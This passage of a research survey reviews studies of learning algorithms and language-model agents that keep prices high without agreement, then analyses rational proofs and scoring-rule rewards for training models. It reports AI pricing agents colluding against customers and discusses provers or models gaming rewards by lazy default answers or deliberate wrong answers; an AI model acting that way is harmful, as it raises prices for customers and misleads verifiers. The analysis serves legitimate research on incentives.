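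### More sellers and less predictable markets

Prices stayed high under most changes to the market. The table shows average profit gains in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| Demand rises and falls at random | 80% with small swings, 70% with larger ones |
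| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Adding sellers makes undercutting more tempting, but it also makes learning harder. With four sellers, each has over 750,000 estimates to learn, compared with 3,375 when there are two. Calvano and colleagues kept β the same, so each estimate received far less exploration. When they allowed more exploration with three sellers, the gain rose from 64% to about 75%. Some of the decline in the table therefore comes from poorer learning rather than stronger competition.

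Random entry and exit did the most damage. Fewer than 10% of those sessions ended in an equilibrium, and undercutting often paid.

A firm would probably train its software in a simulation before using it in a real market, which could avoid the 97 years of learning. To test whether the training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired sellers who had learned with different partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned applied only to their old partners. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, without further random exploration.

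### A faster algorithm

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, asked whether soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm, would learn faster in the same market. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. It can set any price in the range. Unlike in Q-learning, what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. It also learns how much to explore in each situation. Frick's version maximises average profit per period and doesn't discount future profits.

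In 100 runs of 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing, prices first fell towards the one-shot equilibrium and then rose. The final profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. According to the demand formula, sellers who drew prices at random from the whole range would have a gain of about 50%, so a gain of 30% doesn't by itself show that the sellers had learned to coordinate.

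Frick therefore forced each seller in turn to undercut for one period, as Calvano and colleagues had done. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival typically lowered its price for one period, and then the two raised their prices together in small steps. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

In the other 64% of tests, undercutting raised profit, but usually by only hundredths of a percent over 100 periods. Such small gains are weak evidence of punishment, because even an unpunished cut would gain little. At a profit gain of 30%, both sellers charge about 1.56, and the best unpunished cut raises a seller's profit by about 1% for one period. The share of unprofitable cuts also didn't increase as prices rose. It was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive.

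With three sellers, the average gain was about 25%, and undercutting was unprofitable in 30% of cases. Frick also mentions that proximal policy optimisation, another modern algorithm, reached gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which is not an equilibrium because the rival could undercut it without risk.

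### Sellers who are people

Q-learners' high prices would matter less if human sellers reached them just as easily. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares Q-learners with people in a simpler market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

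People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents each time. The Q-learners had finished learning before Werner measured their prices.

| Sellers | People, first game | People, third game | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms charged more than people did, even after the people had gained experience, but with three sellers, people were charging as much as the algorithms by the third game.

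The most successful pairs of algorithms learned to charge 4 if every seller had charged 4 in the previous round or every seller had charged 1, and to charge 1 otherwise. At a price of 4, each of two sellers earns 120 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 3 serves all 60 customers and earns 180, but both sellers then charge 1 and earn 30 before returning to 4. The cut is unprofitable because the seller gains 60 in the first round and loses 90 in the next. With three sellers the same rule would fail, because a cut raises a seller's profit from 80 to 180 and lowers it by only 60 in the next round. Three sellers need a longer punishment to keep the price at 4, and the algorithms in many of Werner's three-seller markets did learn longer ones.

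The comparison gives the algorithms some advantages. Werner used the learning settings that had produced the best-performing algorithm in a large search, reasoning that a firm would choose its algorithm the same way. With two sellers, these settings reduce exploration so slowly that it takes about 460 million periods to fall to 1%, while the people played 53 rounds. The choice of settings made little difference with two sellers, but with three, 53% of strategies across the whole range of settings charged the competitive price.

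Algorithms also lost most of their advantage when they played against people. Averaged over all three games, one person and one algorithm charged 2.61, about the same as two people (2.48). Two people and one algorithm charged 1.32, less than three people did (1.86), although this difference was only marginally significant. The likely reason is that the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after every seller has charged 1, and people who don't know this rule may not all charge 1 at the same time.

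### Sellers and bidders that run on language models

A language model can set prices without practice in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each copy received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

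Prices ended up above the one-shot equilibrium, by an amount that depended on the wording of the instructions. Sellers whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned close to monopoly profit. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting usually sells more, the sellers' average profit corresponded to a gain of about 55%. Replacing a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by the same amount.

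The language-model sellers responded mildly to each other's prices. Under the first set of instructions, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower on average. The Q-learners responded to a forced price cut with a 13% reduction. The two figures come from different kinds of tests, but they suggest that the language models relied less on retaliation.

The effect changed with newer models but persisted. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 sellers given the first instructions charged an average of 1.79 and had a profit gain of about 43%. Two sellers always charging 1.78 would have a gain of 87%, so the GPT-5.2 prices must have varied between sellers, periods or runs.

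Fish and colleagues also ran the first-price auction in which Q-learning bidders had kept the seller's revenue at about a quarter of the item's value. When they told the bidders in the instructions that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the value, which left the seller about 77%. When they told the bidders instead that higher bids win more often, the seller received almost 99%.

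Different firms will often use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of the same market. Each seller used the cheapest current model from a different company, with as little reasoning as possible. With four sellers, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of 200 periods.

| Four sellers | Average profit gain | Average price |
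|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profit because their prices, which never settled, drifted above the monopoly level. A profit gain near or below zero therefore doesn't always mean that customers paid a competitive price.

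The average profit gain was 31% in markets that mixed models and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the gain was significantly lower in the market with one seller of each kind. In mixed markets, the models that kept prices highest tended to earn less than those that priced slightly below them.

These prices were often not an equilibrium. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00 and earned about 0.03 per period. By the demand formula, a seller who cut its price to 1.80 would have earned 0.54 in that period. Lee calculates that a seller who charges 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Sellers also rarely retaliated. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their price in only about a fifth of cases when a rival newly undercut them.

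Both studies kept the models' parameters fixed during the market experiments, so the models adapted only through the price history and their own notes. They started with whatever earlier training had taught them about prices and price wars. The results show how trained models behave when given a pricing task, but not how a model would eventually behave if it were trained further with its market profits as the reward.

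### Petrol stations in Germany

Frick and Lee both discuss real-market evidence from research by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. When nearby competitors had both adopted it, their average margins rose by almost a third, but when only one station had, its margin did not change significantly. This suggests that the software affected competition between stations, since a station that adopted it alone should also have benefited if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better.

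Margins rose gradually over about two years. These stations changed prices about once an hour, so two years is about 17,500 periods. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 50 times as many to settle, and Frick's runs lasted nearly three times as long. So the stations' software probably didn't learn to charge high prices from scratch the way both kinds of simulated seller did. It may have started from past data or from training in a simulation. Frick points out that in research by Byrne and de Roos, people also took about two years to coordinate on higher petrol prices.

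Werner notes that nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations used, because pricing software is usually proprietary. A survey Werner cites found that 27% of the pricing tools sold to sellers on platforms such as Amazon are claimed to use self-learning algorithms, while 44% of providers use simpler methods such as fixed rules. Software that learned to avoid competition could explain the rise in margins, but so could station owners choosing rules that match a rival's price.

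## Whether the sellers learned to punish or failed to learn

The high prices that Q-learning sellers reach have two possible explanations. Each seller may have learned to answer a rival's price cut with low prices, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Or undercutting would be profitable, but neither seller has learned this. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious.

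If the collusion is genuine, the sellers are at an equilibrium of the repeated game, so further training would not change prices. If it is spurious, a better algorithm or more experience could lead them to a more profitable reply, and the high prices might disappear.

### High prices without threats

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, showed that prices can stay high even when the threat of punishment has no effect. In their model, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 each to make, and customers pay up to 10. The sellers maximize only current profit, so later punishment can't deter them, and the equilibrium price is just above 2. When sellers updated only their profit estimate for the price they had charged, they settled on prices far above that. When they also worked out what every other price would have earned, they quickly reached the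 competitive price.

Working out exactly how a seller would have done at another price requires knowing the demand for the product. A simpler method assumes only that demand falls as the price rises, so a seller that sold nothing at 8 can infer that it would have sold nothing at 9. This method lowered prices much more than extra random exploration did.

Asker and colleagues then gave the sellers a memory of past prices and made future profits count. Full counterfactual feedback still lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. The threat of punishment explains part of the remaining gap. Asker and colleagues compared these sellers with ones that couldn't respond to past prices and concluded that a significant part of the gap was unrelated to punishment.

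According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin had also blamed poor learning, attributing seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. The paper proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in a high price because they never learn what undercutting would earn.

Calvano and colleagues replied that the outcome depends on how the sellers explore. In Asker and colleagues' main experiments, all estimates started too high, as they did for Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, and the sellers never explored at random. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market where identical products cost 1 and customers pay up to 2. When the sellers had no memory, those whose estimates started too high again settled on prices well above cost, while those that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available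 price above cost.

Sellers that had memory and explored at random charged competitive prices when they gave future profits little weight, and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they gave them a lot of weight. When the sellers' estimates started too high, prices were high even if the sellers ignored the future. High prices that appear only when threats could work are good evidence that the sellers' responses to each other matter, but they don't prove that either seller's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

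### Two prices instead of fifteen

With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. This leaves 256 strategy pairs, few enough to check them all. When both sellers use the same one of these three strategies, they can be at an equilibrium:

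- **Always low.** Charge 1.47 whatever happened before.
- **Grim trigger.** Charge 1.92 until someone charges 1.47, then charge 1.47 forever.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift.** Charge 1.92 if both sellers charged the same price last time, and 1.47 otherwise.

In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift, 2% with grim trigger and 4% with always low. The other 53% were not at an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so at least two fifths of the high pricing came from pairs that were not at an equilibrium that punishes undercutting.

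Den Boer and colleagues also showed that a forced price cut can appear to trigger punishment when the sellers are not at an equilibrium. In their example, the first seller cuts its price for one period and gains 0.030. Both then charge the low price once, which costs the first seller 0.115, and return to the high price. But if the second seller cuts its price, the first doesn't respond, so the second could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

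Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would expose this pair, because the second seller's cut is profitable. If such lopsided pairs were common, about half of all forced cuts would be profitable. In the original experiment with 15 prices, fewer than 5% were. The example shows that the test can mislead, but it can't explain most of the original results.

Their other objections concern whether a firm would use these algorithms at all. At the original discount factor of 0.95, a seller's profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to the total discounted value of its profits. During those first periods, the sellers set prices almost entirely at random, and they earn more than the competitive profit only because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. They learn to keep prices high hundreds of thousands of periods later, when the extra profit, discounted back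 to the start, is worth almost nothing.

The sellers also start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and price list, although one of them could do better by choosing differently. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller facing a Q-learner had a profit gain of 62% using the no-regret algorithm Exp3 and 49% using Q-learning. The Q-learner's gain fell to 26% when its rival used Exp3. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. That makes accidental collusion less likely in practice, but it doesn't show what the trained sellers have learned.

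### An audit of 1,024 pairs

To examine whether the sellers learned to punish or failed to learn, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods in the original 15-price market and then switched learning off. Prices averaged 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. That corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

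They first repeated the forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, as in the original experiment. Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, before prices recovered.

Epivent and Lambin had already found that these sellers respond to price rises as they do to cuts. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), this was true even of sellers that had learned prices below the competitive level. Such a response to a price rise is a strange way to protect high prices. Calvano and colleagues replied that it doesn't rule out genuine collusion, because a grim trigger strategy also punishes price rises, but they found it puzzling that sellers would learn this by trial and error.

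The audit also examined why prices recover. With learning off, a pair's next prices depend only on the two sellers' last prices, so each of the 225 possible states leads to exactly one next state. In each of 914 pairs, every state eventually led to the same fixed pair of prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials and took 5 periods on average, while pairs with random estimates returned in only 70% and took 14 periods.

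The original paper reported a single resting pattern in 92% of sessions and interpreted it as a sign that sellers had learned to resume cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a recovery that follows any disturbance can't be evidence of punishment. But it isn't evidence against punishment either, because two win-stay, lose-shift sellers also return to the high price from every state, and their strategies punish undercutting.

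In another test, the trained sellers faced an opponent that used grim trigger and started at a high price. Within four periods, 77% of them undercut this opponent and so lost its cooperation for good. They had apparently not learned to recognise an opponent that punishes. However, they had also not trained against this opponent, and trained sellers generally do badly against unfamiliar ones.

### One price cut and a better plan

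The audit's strongest evidence concerns profit. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it earned the seller 0.035 at first and cost it 0.208 afterwards. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that a seller could raise its long-run profit by 17.5% on average by switching to the best strategy against its partner's fixed one. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

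This seems to contradict the original experiment, in which about half of the sessions were at a Nash equilibrium and sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not playing their best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. They read the original method as testing a change to one price, at a point the sellers actually reach, followed by a return to the learned strategy. Their own calculation lets the seller change its whole strategy.

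A made-up example shows how the results can differ this much. In the earlier case, a price cut from 1.78 to 1.62 is unprofitable because the rival responds with 1.54 and the first seller then follows its learned strategy slowly back to 1.78.

But suppose that if the first seller stayed at 1.62, the rival would charge 1.54 for one period and then 1.85 from then on, because it never learned what to do in this situation. The first seller would earn 0.239 in the period of punishment and 0.383 in each later period, compared with 0.323 when both charge 1.78. By the demand formula, its long-run profit would rise by about 16%. A check that returns the seller to its learned strategy after one cut would miss this gain.

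The original experiment's other figures are consistent with such plans. Across all 225 states, including those that sellers never reach in normal play, the average loss from choosing the wrong price once was 1.8% of long-run profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain repeated in every period is worth 20 times as much as a single one. A plan that gained about 0.9% at each step would therefore gain 17.5% in total.

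If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have read the method correctly, the sessions counted as equilibria passed a weaker test than a Nash equilibrium requires. Differences in training may also contribute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed time and reset the prices every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs without resets until the strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best reply was smaller but still large, at 10.4%, although five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

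The calculation also assumes that the partner never adapts. A partner that was still learning might stop charging 1.85 after losing customers for long enough, so a seller could not count on earning the extra 17.5% indefinitely.

### When trained sellers meet strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers from different training runs. With learning turned off, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on average. It fell just as far when both sellers had learned to charge the same price with their original partners. In the original experiment, which left learning on, collusion collapsed similarly and then partly recovered.

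Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, earlier ran this test with learning turned off in a market with 20 prices. Sellers that had trained with different partners charged the one-shot equilibrium price on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this collapse in prices to overfitting, meaning that each seller's strategy fitted only the partner it had trained with. When the sellers were allowed to keep learning, prices rose again, but so slowly that Eschenbaum and colleagues thought this was probably infeasible in a real market.

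Re-matching sellers with new partners can't separate genuine from spurious collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out that many strategies can support high prices in a repeated game, so two sellers taken from different equilibria may fail to cooperate even if each was playing a best reply to its old partner. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) adds that such a test can't separate adaptation to one partner from the general disruption of meeting a new one.

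Eschenbaum and colleagues found one kind of seller whose high prices hardly changed when it faced a new rival, the kind that could remember only its own last price. These sellers reached high prices in only some of the markets tested, mainly those with higher costs. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so the high prices that held up best against new rivals did not depend on punishment.

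In practice, firms also choose which trained strategy to use and how quickly it should adapt. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models this as a game in which sellers make these choices and then compete for a limited number of rounds. When costs were equal, Q-learning, a bandit algorithm and language models each had at least one equilibrium choice that led to high prices. Unequal costs greatly reduced this effect, as did a shorter time horizon for Q-learners.

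Luo and colleagues found no credible threats, meaning punishments that are in the punisher's own interest to carry out, among the trained pairs. But some Q-learning strategies kept prices high even when the rival played a best reply, so a profitable deviation doesn't have to return prices to the competitive level. In the example above, the sellers end up charging 1.62 and 1.85, both well above the competitive price of 1.47.

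### Whether better learning lowers prices

In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, longer exploration made equilibria that punish undercutting more common. The share of pairs that ended with grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift rose from 1% when exploration faded fastest to 55% when it faded 10,000 times more slowly. In the original market, too, sellers that explored more were more often at an equilibrium by that study's test, and their profits stayed high. If the high prices were only a failure to explore, longer exploration should have reduced them.

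Exploration that never fades can have the opposite effect. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. The reason may be that win-stay, lose-shift stops being an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, it is an equilibrium only if sellers choose at random less than about 29% of the time. The strategy's disappearance at higher rates of exploration therefore doesn't show that the collusion was spurious.

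Some of the high prices in the audit look like a simple failure to learn. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without extending training, the average index fell to 0.23, with almost no variation between pairs. By the demand formula, that index corresponds almost exactly to the best price against a rival that charges random prices. With 200 prices, each seller has eight million estimates to learn in two million periods, so most of the estimates can never change. These sellers had probably not learned to respond to each other at all.

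The 15-price sellers had learned more than that. Their prices depend on memory and on how much future profits count, and the rival's response makes a simple price cut unprofitable. But the audit is strong evidence that most pairs are not at an equilibrium, so the theory of repeated games doesn't guarantee that further training would keep their prices high. It is unknown whether longer training would remove the profitable deviations and leave prices high, or lead sellers to find those deviations and lower prices. Testing this would require training many more than five pairs until their strategies stop changing, with different amounts of exploration, and measuring both their prices and the gain from a best reply.

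## A single prover paid by a scoring rule

The bidders and sellers in the earlier cases changed one another's payoffs as they learned, whereas a rational proof has only one paid participant. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the idea for a verifier that needs the answer to a computation it is too weak to carry out. The verifier pays a stronger prover without checking whether the answer is right, using a rule under which the true answer earns strictly more on average than any other.

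### Paying for a count

Azar and Micali's main example is counting. Take a logical formula with n variables, each true or false, and ask how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs make it true. The formula "(A or B) and C" is true for three of its eight inputs. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ inputs, far too many to try, but anyone can test a single input quickly. The protocol uses one such test:

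1. The prover reports the share q of inputs that make the formula true.
2. The verifier picks one input at random and evaluates the formula on it. The result b is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.
3. The verifier pays 1 − (b − q)².

Azar and Micali's own payment is exactly twice this amount, which makes no difference to which report is best. The formula is the Brier rule, a proper scoring rule like the logarithmic one that Miller and colleagues used in peer prediction. For "(A or B) and C", the true share is 3/8, and the payments are:

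| Reported share | Payment if b = 1 | Payment if b = 0 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | 0.438 | 0.938 | 0.750 |
| 3/8 (true) | 0.609 | 0.859 | 0.766 |
| 4/8 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 8/8 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |

In general, if the true share is p, the average payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The prover controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the payment otherwise. The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. The verifier can use the reported share to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least half of the inputs make the formula true.

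### One optimiser instead of a game

A report of 3/8 earns the prover 0.766 on average, whatever anyone else does and whatever the prover reported before, whereas under output agreement a grader's payoff from honesty depended on how many other graders were honest. The prover has nobody to collude with, and its optimisation problem has a single best report, so there is no second equilibrium. Moving a report closer to the true share always raises its average payment. This holds as long as the verifier's rule stays fixed, since a verifier that was also learning would turn the problem back into a game.

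The prover also gets counterfactual feedback, because once it knows b, it can use the scoring rule to calculate what every other report would have earned. Q-learning bidders kept their bids low partly because they lacked this kind of feedback.

In a longer conversation, a prover might lie in one answer to make later questions more profitable. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments. They scale each successive payment by a further factor of Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the smallest average loss from a lie, so all later payments together can't make up for a lie now. With ten variables, neighbouring shares differ by 1/1,024, and Δ is about a millionth. The second answer is therefore worth about a millionth as much as the first. Truth is still strictly best in every round, but a small lie in the second answer costs only about a trillionth of the first payment.

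The theorem assumes a prover that maximises its average payment. Azar and Micali remark that this prover need not care about money and could be any process whose output maximises the reward. For the theorem to apply to a learning agent, training would have to produce such a process.

### An incentive too faint to learn from

Suppose a verifier trains a prover on formulas whose true shares are 0.49 or 0.51, equally often. The following figures are illustrative and calculated from the payment rule, not measured in an experiment.

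A prover that always answers 0.5 does no work and earns exactly 0.75 every time. If the true share is 0.51 and the prover reports it, it earns 0.7599 when b is 1 and 0.7399 when b is 0, for an average of 0.7501. Reporting honestly therefore earns only 0.0001 more on average than always answering 0.5, while single payments vary with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The standard error of the average after N payments is 0.01/√N, so the gap equals one standard error after about 10,000 payments and two after about 40,000.

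The incentive to be honest is strict, but a learner could easily miss it. Even without noise, the incentive would change behavior slowly. Under the replicator equation, honest provers would spread from any positive share, but they would take about 46,000 units of time to grow from 1% to 50% of the population, compared with about 420 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for peer grading.

Paying more doesn't help, because it multiplies the gap and the noise by the same factor. The verifier could average the payment over 100 random inputs per report, which would cut the number of payments to about 100, but it would still have to run 10,000 tests. A different payment rule wouldn't solve the problem either, because one random input reveals very little about a share so close to a half. If the verifier paid 1 for guessing b correctly, the right guess would earn 0.02 more on average than the wrong one.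 Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.51 instead of 0.49 earns only 0.0004 more. The gap is 50 times larger with guessing, but so is the noise, so both rules need about 2,500 tests for the gap to reach one standard error.

For a single formula, then, the payments contain no more information than the verifier could get by testing inputs itself. If a formula has 20 variables and about half of its inputs satisfy it, a learner would need about a trillion payments to tell the exact count from one that differs by 1, whereas testing every input would take about a million evaluations. Training on payments is worthwhile only if the prover can already count satisfying inputs or learns a method on some formulas that also works on others.

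Incentives can also be weak in rational proofs. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) point out in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* that telling the truth may earn a prover less than one extra cent, so a lazy prover may return a wrong answer to save effort. They measure the strength of the incentive by the utility gap. In a protocol with a gap of u and a maximum payment of 1, any strategy that gives a wrong answer loses the prover more than 1/u on average, so a small u means a strong incentive.

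A larger budget does work against laziness. If the effort of counting outweighs any gain below 0.001, the prover won't count for a gain of 0.0001, but it will if the verifier multiplies all payments by 100, which raises the gain to 0.01. A learner trying to detect the gain is also affected by the noise in the payments, which the utility gap doesn't measure. For example, Chen and colleagues show how to replace varying payments with a simple acceptance or rejection that has the same average. In the illustration, a prover would then earn 1 with probability 0.7501 instead of 0.75. The average gain is unchanged, but the standard deviation rises to 0.43, and it takes about 19 million payments for the gain to equal one standard error.

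For some problems, Chen and colleagues describe protocols with much stronger incentives, in which a wrong answer costs the prover a fixed fraction of the budget however long the input is. These cover many optimisation problems, which are thought to be easier than counting. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, show that for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, no rational proof can have both short messages and a gap that isn't vanishingly small. They get around this by assuming a prover with limited computing power.

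Ordinary interactive proofs use a verifier that accepts or rejects a claim after questioning the prover. It accepts a true claim from an honest prover at least two thirds of the time and a false one at most a third of the time, so a reward for acceptance would be clearly higher on average for true claims. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs single-prover proofs of this kind for tasks that rely on human judgement. One condition is that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A share of 0.51 might not meet that condition, because changing a few answers could move it below a half. The paper studies what a verifier can check and does not train a prover.

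### Honest work that the prover never tries

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a formula and reports 0.5 every time. Each attempt earns 0.75, so GRPO doesn't update the model, as in majority-vote training once all attempts agree. The model gets no signal towards counting, much as a losing bidder in a second-price auction gets no signal towards bidding its true value. Counterfactual feedback doesn't remove this problem, because it shows what a report of 0.51 would have earned on one formula but not how to work out which formulas should get that report.

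Random variation in the reports would not be enough either. If the model reports 0.49 or 0.51 at random, it earns 0.7499 on average, slightly less than it gets for 0.5, so training would push it back to the default answer. The same happens if the model tries to count but picks the right one of the two shares less than 75% of the time, because reporting that share outright then earns less than always answering 0.5.

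The payment rule rewards a model that allows for its mistakes. If its count is right 60% of the time, its best reports are 0.502 and 0.498. But these earn on average only 0.000004 more than reporting 0.5, and it takes about 250,000 payments for that gain to equal one standard error. Early progress towards counting therefore produces a much weaker signal than accurate counting does. For a single formula, the average payment has one peak as the report varies, but a model's parameters determine its reports on all formulas at once, and training can stall far from honest counting.

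A verifier could make learning easier by starting with formulas whose shares are far from one half. If the true shares are 0.1 and 0.9, a prover that reports them honestly earns 0.16 more on average than one that always answers 0.5, and this gain equals one standard error after two or three payments. A method learned on such formulas might not carry over to harder ones.

Work on mathematical proof has a similar starting problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The paper assumes that the model starts with some basic ability to write proofs. The reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, so a model that never produced a valid proof would have nothing to learn from.

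### Models trained on scoring rules

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the payments of a rational proof. The closest experiments train language models to forecast events. The model reports a probability, and a scoring rule determines its reward based on whether the event happens. This is the counting protocol with a real event in place of the random input.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and rewarded its forecasts using the Brier rule. With standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges.

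Dividing by the standard deviation can undo a truthful payment rule. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and half of the model's attempts forecast 10% while the other half forecast 0. Under the Brier rule, the honest forecast does better, with an average squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.10. But the forecast of 0 does slightly better in the 90% of cases where the event doesn't happen, and much worse in the other 10%. The division makes both differences the same size, so the forecast of 0 scores higher on average. In the counting example, the same division would push a report of 0.51 towards 1. The count would then be wrong, although the verifier would still correctly conclude that more than half of the inputs make the formula true.

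The model's mean squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.192 after further training without the division, on a set that included 100,000 generated questions. Polymarket's prices had an error of 0.151. *FutureWorld* (2026) also reports better forecasts from a model trained on Brier rewards, in this case on questions whose outcomes were still unknown when the model predicted them.

Models trained with different truthful rules can also learn different behaviour. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five rules that all make the true probability the best report. They trained each copy on the same 7,076 questions for 200 updates and did not divide by the standard deviation. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events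 happened.

| Training rule | Mean squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences among the first four rules may be due to chance. Beta(8,8) improved calibration much less than the others. A likely reason is that only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts were low. Under this rule, an honest forecast always has the highest expected score, but a small error near 10% lowers that score by less than a thousandth as much as an equal error near 50%.

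Scoring rules also work when the verifier has an answer key. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. They rewarded correct answers and subtracted the squared error of the confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when they rewarded only correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

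Their proof that this reward favours correct answers requires a bounded scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. With the Brier rule, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, and the deliberate error still earns 0.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also found a weak incentive in practice. The Brier rule alone gave little signal about correctness on hard questions, where the model had low confidence in its answer. Adding a separate reward for correct answers raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of cases and otherwise made low-confidence guesses. A verifier in a rational proof can't add such a reward,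 because it doesn't know the correct answer.

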